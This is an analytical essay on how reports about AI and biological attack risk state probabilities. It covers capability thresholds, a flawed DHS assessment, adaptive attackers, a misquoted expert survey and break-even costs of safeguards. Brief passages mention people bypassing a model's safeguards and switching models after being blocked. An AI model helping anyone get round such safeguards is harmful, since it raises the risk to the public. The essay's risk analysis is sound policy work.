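Mentioning terrorism can similarly raise what people will pay for protection. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people to price life insurance for a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for cover against terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

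A story in which an attacker consults a chatbot, obtains materials, makes a virus and releases it requires all four steps to succeed. If each step had a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 6%. The detail may still make the story more convincing than a plain statement that an attack could happen.

None of these experiments tested readers of reports on AI and biological weapons, and no published experiment appears to have. The payments were hypothetical, and officials who have advisers and weeks to decide may reason better than people answering a questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the mistake less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. The experiments offer a plausible reason why a warning about severity can be persuasive without a likelihood, but they don't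 show that it explains any particular law or headline.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

Developers' capability thresholds are formal rules for acting on what a model can do, and they don't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that companies setting such thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without also considering how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make the thresholds too strict, since other barriers may prevent the harm. Thresholds set without a likelihood estimate could also be too lenient if many people were ready to use even modest help.

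The word "risk" sometimes hides the lack of a probability judgment. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by what models could do. A risk threshold in their sense might require that a system not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage by more than some number of percentage points.

One recommended approach has three steps. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the ways a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. For everyday decisions, it tests its AI models against that capability threshold, because capability is easier to measure than risk.

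A regulator could use Righetti's model to convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose the regulator allows AI to add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In the model, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.03 points to that chance, if nothing else changes. The capability threshold would therefore be an uplift of about 6.4 points in a laboratory trial.

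| Science graduates who try each year | Uplift that would add 0.2 points to the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0.3 per million | 0.64 points |
| 0.03 per million (Righetti's main figure) | 6.4 points |
| 0.001 per million (his appendix figure) | None, since even universal success would add only about 0.1 points |

The capability threshold depends heavily on how often people try, which is the least certain part of the model. A company that sets a threshold without estimating this rate has still made an assumption about it, but nobody else can see or challenge that assumption.

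Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection to risk thresholds, so they want thresholds to inform decisions about AI without determining them. Choosing a threshold is also hard. In other industries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Even the loosest of these thresholds would be useless for biological attacks at present, because experts cannot agree whether the yearly chance is nearer one in 100 or one in 20,000.

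Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could each judge one stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. But the combined estimate would be too low if each assessor considered the average attacker rather than attackers who had completed the earlier stages.

Their advice on wording applies to TIME's headline. They want limits on added risk stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. They don't entirely follow this advice. One of their examples is a company that accepts "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that someone acquires a biological weapon, which could mean a rise of 0.01 percentage points or of one ten-thousandth of the existing risk.

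### Who can estimate what

The best defence of capability thresholds is that a developer can measure what its model does but not how many people want to cause an epidemic. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know about capabilities and usage, while governments have intelligence on the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. A company that waited for a reliable attack probability might never add safeguards, and inventing a figure would make its decision look more rigorous than it was.

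This defence is strong, though companies do know something about intent. They can see some attempts at misuse in their own records, and one of the Imperial scientists mentioned Anthropic's recent disclosures of these. More importantly, the defence justifies companies in leaving the likelihood estimate to others, but someone still has to make it.

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose models to "take into consideration their severity and probability". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to estimate both for each such risk, in numbers or in words. These developers also set their own risk tiers, which they must define in terms of model capabilities. The EU therefore asks for a likelihood judgment from companies, which lack the intelligence that governments hold.

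California's SB 53 defines the severity of a catastrophic risk by a number of deaths and an amount of damage. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but does not attach a probability to either word. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on the Californian approach.

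The UK government has access to intelligence and a state institute that tests models, so it could combine the two kinds of evidence. But in the written answer about the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's parent department also said that it "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities" in areas that belong to other departments. Those departments may have unpublished thresholds. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of Parliament asks what the government could do to stop the release of a model that the institute judged to pose "a serious risk of assisting users" with such weapons. Even this question concerns the risk that a model will help, not how likely anyone is to use that help.

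SecureBio describes a case in which a model's capability caused alarm before anyone had settled who should respond. After Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, US officials feared that people could bypass its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio writes that, for biology, policymakers still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

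## Whether reports should state probabilities

Writers have some reason to leave out the probability of a biological attack. US officials and others have tried to estimate it for more than twenty years, and specialists have found serious faults in the results. But most of those specialists wanted better estimates rather than none.

### The first official assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and defence. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and issued a secret report that October, according to the National Academies.

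According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the assessment relied on dozens of weapons experts, who estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as the choice of a target or a pathogen. Analysts multiplied these probabilities along every branch of an event tree, a diagram of possible sequences of events, and used other models to estimate casualties. They then ranked 28 pathogens by risk.

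DHS asked for an outside review, which appeared as the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The reviewers found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues, all members of the review committee, add that the disease models needed inputs that nobody had measured for any of the pathogens, so the results looked much more precise than they were. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for deciding how to reduce risks. In a public reply, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations".

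Parnell and colleagues call quantifying risk a prerequisite for explaining risks to policymakers and deciding what to do about them, and the committee did not tell DHS to stop using numbers. They wanted simpler models that officials could understand and rerun with their own scenarios.

The reviewers could also find the mistakes only because DHS had stated its assumptions as numbers. If DHS had written that terrorists "could obtain" several dangerous pathogens, its judgment might have been just as poor, but nobody could have checked the arithmetic.

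### Attackers who adapt

The committee's main criticism was that the event tree treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like earthquakes. Experts assigned a probability to each choice a terrorist might make, but a terrorist will pick whichever option looks best. Parnell and colleagues imagine the same method applied before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

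Analysts can solve part of that problem by adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios, since any single one in a long list will look improbable. But this does not help if the probabilities ignore what attackers want. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten targets, nine where 100 people would die and one where 10,000 would. If analysts treat each target as equally likely, the average toll is 1,090 deaths. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will choose the tenth target, and the toll will be 10,000.

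Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an estimate of an attack's likelihood can become wrong once the attacker knows it. In one of their examples, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because defences may be ready, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening.

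Keeping the ranking secret would not be enough, because attackers may know things that defenders do not. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and without defences either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or spread defences across both, cutting each plan's toll to 200,000. If the attacker chooses the plan with better odds, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average and spreading saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, spreading saves 576,000 on average and concentrating on B saves 540,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

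Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In invented data from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, yet B works about twice as often as A among both skilled and unskilled attackers. A has the higher overall rate because skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and unskilled attackers most of the B attacks. A defender who relied on the overall rates and strengthened defences against A could push both groups towards B, which works better for them.

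Someone stopped by one developer's safeguards may turn to another model, so a safeguard that blocks 90% of misuse on one system could reduce the probability of an attack by much less than 90%. An estimate of a safeguard's effect has to allow for this.

These are good reasons not to publish a ranking of pathogens or targets, but much weaker reasons to withhold an overall probability. Someone who reads that lone attackers have a 0.15% chance of causing an epidemic next year does not learn which route is undefended. Brown and Cox would still use numbers, but they would replace each single probability with a set of possible ones, then choose the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critic, they write that the usefulness of probabilistic assessment "depends on how it is done".

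### Too few attacks to test a model

A harder problem is that nobody can test the estimates. *Rare Events* (2009), a study for the US Department of Defense by the JASON group of scientists, concluded that predictive models of events that have not occurred cannot be validated, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON warned against building models too early, at the expense of collecting data. It also rejected the idea that the threat was urgent enough to justify relaxing scientific standards.

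JASON distinguished between predicting a particular event and assessing a risk. It noted that scientists in some fields can usefully estimate the chance of large, rare events from small, common ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses statistics to forecast the chance of another terrorist attack as large as September 11 within a decade.

This approach is less promising for epidemics. Analysts can measure how quickly bombings become rarer as the death toll rises because there have been many of them. There have been very few biological attacks, and an epidemic differs from a poisoning in more than size because it depends on the disease spreading from person to person.

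JASON recommended modelling "smaller, well-defined, testable pieces" of the problem instead. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested one such piece, and some forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing the results. But no trial can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. An estimate that combines tested and untested pieces is still useful if readers can tell which are which. Righetti lets readers do this by rating the evidence for each of his factors.

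The untested pieces depend on expert judgment, which has a mixed record. Brown and Cox, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, claim that experts' forecasts of what political leaders and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues as a sign that such forecasts show promise where there is no obvious record of past events to count. As an example of how far experts can disagree, he describes two specialists who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

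Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Righetti cites the essay to make a more modest point, that forecasters should clearly explain how they reached their numbers. The objection is probably stronger for human extinction than for biological attacks, where researchers can measure some of the steps. It still applies to estimates of how many people would attempt an attack.

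### What happened to the Lugar survey

People can repeat even a carefully qualified number without its qualifications. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, a survey of experts on weapons of mass destruction. Of the 132 experts he approached, 85 replied. He asked them for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

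| Answer | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 19.7% | 32.6% |

The averages were higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high figures, including four who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more. Lugar did not define "numerous", so respondents may have had attacks of very different sizes in mind. He stressed that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", and he did not send it to officials serving in the administration, which left out many people with access to current intelligence.

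Lugar's press release, as quoted in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, gave the ten-year risk of a major biological attack as "greater than 30 percent". That was the average of the survey responses, while the typical respondent had said 20%. The survey report also put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at "as high as 50%" over five years. Fox News left out "as high as" in its headline, *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack*.

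Lugar had never asked the experts for a combined figure. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that no combination of the averages or medians produces his 50% for five years or his 70% for ten. But if the four kinds of attack are independent, the medians imply a 48% chance of at least one attack in five years and 67% in ten, which he could have rounded to get his figures. If so, he assumed the risks were independent after writing in the previous sentence that they were not.

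Booker and colleagues looked at documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023 and found that most ignored the senator's caution. An online appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes one paper that gives 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey question was about an attack anywhere in the world. Even Righetti, twenty years later, writes that experts in the survey estimated a 50% likelihood of an attack over five years.

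According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the survey has happened since. This does not show that the typical respondent was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. The median respondent had given a 90% chance of five years without a major biological attack. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless suggested in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. If the ten-year medians for all four kinds of attack were right, and the risks were independent, there was still about a 33% chance of a decade with no attack. The record is therefore only mild evidence that the group was too pessimistic, though the four respondents who said 97% or more were almost certainly mistaken.

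An estimate in words would have had the same problems. In December 2008, a commission created by Congress warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). That means a probability above 50%, which is higher than most of Lugar's respondents had given for any one weapon. The forecast was also harder to test, because the commission could have explained five years without such an attack by saying that the world had acted decisively.

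Writers can make an estimate harder to misuse by putting its range and main condition in the same sentence, so that anyone who drops them has to rewrite the sentence. Writers can also publish the combined figure that readers will want and explain how they calculated it, so that readers don't have to improvise one.

### Secret intelligence and fast-changing models

Public reports leave out some of the best evidence on intent because intelligence agencies keep it secret. A public estimate could therefore be badly wrong in a way that only a few officials can see. But a government could publish a broad probability range without the secret evidence and let outside reviewers with security clearance check the reasoning. The National Research Council's committee did something similar when it examined the details of a secret assessment and then published its criticisms.

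The speed of AI development is a more practical obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting at which one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A probability based on those models would have been out of date before officials read it. The Federation advises policymakers to avoid overconfidence in both directions, because impressive answers from a model may not lead to practical ability and today's barriers may not last.

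Conditional estimates go out of date more slowly. A forecast of what would follow if AI raised novices' laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points does not depend on which AI model produces that increase, or when. Righetti also put the model behind his estimate online so readers can change the assumptions and see how the result changes. Analysts still need to revise such an estimate when safeguards change or new evidence about attackers appears, but they do not have to start again with each new AI model.

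### What an unstated number hides

Anyone who decides how to respond to a report has to assume something about how likely an attack is. If a report says that a model "could assist" an attacker, an official who approves an expensive safeguard has treated an attack as reasonably probable, and one who does nothing has treated it as very improbable. When the report gives no probability, its readers have to estimate one themselves, although they usually know less about biology and terrorism than the writers do and may not notice that they are making an estimate.

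Readers cannot challenge an assumption about probability that a report leaves unstated, and the same is true of capability thresholds. Righetti's report gives two very different rates for how often people would try to cause an epidemic, and readers can see the conflict because he published both. A report that described attackers only as "rare but determined" could contain the same inconsistency without anyone noticing.

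Safeguards also compete for money with hospitals, vaccines and other defences. The paper quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory calls it "a meaningless exercise" to weigh the costs and benefits of a defence without knowing how likely an attack is. It notes that most of Lugar's respondents put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and that a 50% risk would justify five times as much defensive spending as a 10% risk.

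"Meaningless" is too strong, however. An official does not need to know whether the risk is 10% or 50% if a safeguard would be worth buying even if the risk were only 1%.

### When the missing number matters

A break-even calculation shows how high the risk must be before a safeguard is worth its cost. The calculations below are illustrative arithmetic with invented costs, and no study has published them. They use the value of about $8.75 million that Righetti gives to each death prevented. If a safeguard costs *C* dollars a year and removes a share *s* of the risk that AI adds, it pays for itself when

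expected deaths added by AI each year ≥ C / (s × $8.75 million)

The last column of the table converts these deaths into a probability, using Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

| Yearly cost | Share of added risk removed | Added deaths a year needed to break even | Equivalent rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Half | About 230 | 0.009 percentage points |
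| $10 billion | Half | About 2,300 | 0.09 points |
| $100 billion | Half | About 23,000 | 0.9 points |
| $500 billion | All | About 57,000 | 2.3 points |

Righetti's central estimate is that AI with the abilities he imagines would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. At that figure, the $1 billion safeguard would be worth about fifty times its cost. It would still be worth its cost under much lower assumptions. If people without PhDs try only as often as his appendix suggests, and AI helps science graduates by 10 percentage points in the laboratory but has no other effect, AI would add about 260 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the 230 needed to justify the cost.

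The $500 billion measure fails on the central estimate of 12,000 added deaths, since AI would have to add almost five times as many, about 57,000, to justify the cost. But that estimate compares medians. Comparing averages, on the same lognormal assumption as before, gives about 50,000, which is close to the number needed. The $100 billion measure would fail on the medians and pass easily on the averages. To decide on measures this expensive, officials need a much better estimate of likelihood than anyone has.

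Brown and Cox point out that information has no value for a decision it cannot change, even if it makes predictions more accurate. Another year of research into attackers' motives would probably not change the case for the $1 billion safeguard, but it could easily determine whether the $100 billion one is worth buying.

A capability finding may therefore be enough to justify a cheap measure if it is combined with a rough idea of how many people would try to cause an epidemic. If nobody wanted to, even $1 billion would be wasted.

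The calculation counts only deaths, and only those from epidemics that lone attackers start, which makes safeguards look less worthwhile than they are. It also assumes that the safeguard works as planned and has no drawback except its price, which makes safeguards look better. If the $1 billion measure delayed medical research that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, the break-even point would rise from about 230 added deaths to about 2,200. The $8.75 million figure is also specific to the US, and an epidemic would kill people in many countries whose governments use other values.

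### What a report could state

Reports have options between stating a single probability and stating none. Righetti recommends adding a qualitative account to the numbers, to give detail and draw on national security expertise. He also reviews research that supports using simple models and a representative range of expert opinion.

At a minimum, readers need to know who the attacker is, what the risk was before AI, which safeguards the writers assume, what period the estimate covers and how wide the range is. They also need a definition of the event and of the AI ability in question. Righetti's main forecast includes all of these.

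| What to state | Righetti's forecast |
|---|---|
| Actor | One person or a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation |
| Event | An epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years |
| Period | One year |
| Baseline | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) |
| AI ability | Helps 10% more science graduates to make a virus, and helps to write satisfactory attack plans |
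| Safeguards | No new ones |
| Probability with AI | 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) |

A report can state the estimate, its conditions and its uncertainty in two sentences: "If AI gains these abilities and nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would rise from about 0.15% to 1.0%. The true figures could plausibly be about ten times higher or lower." The second sentence is approximate, but it is short enough for a summary or a news story.

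Even a range that wide can settle some decisions, as with the $1 billion safeguard. Readers can also infer from it that a confident claim at either extreme needs more evidence than its author is likely to have.

Many testers will have no basis for filling in the last row, the probability. A state institute that has measured only what a model can do could fill in the actor, the AI ability and the safeguards, and write "not estimated" for the probability. It could also list what someone would need to know to estimate it, such as how many people try each year and what stops them.

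For specialised biological tools, even the row on AI ability may be hard to fill, because direct tests are expensive and can spread dangerous information. Smith and colleagues would therefore consider testing only the tools that still cause concern after their literature-based assessments. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows which step in weapons development holds people back most. A report on such a tool should state this uncertainty next to its findings, because a tool that makes an easy step easier may add almost nothing to the probability of an attack.
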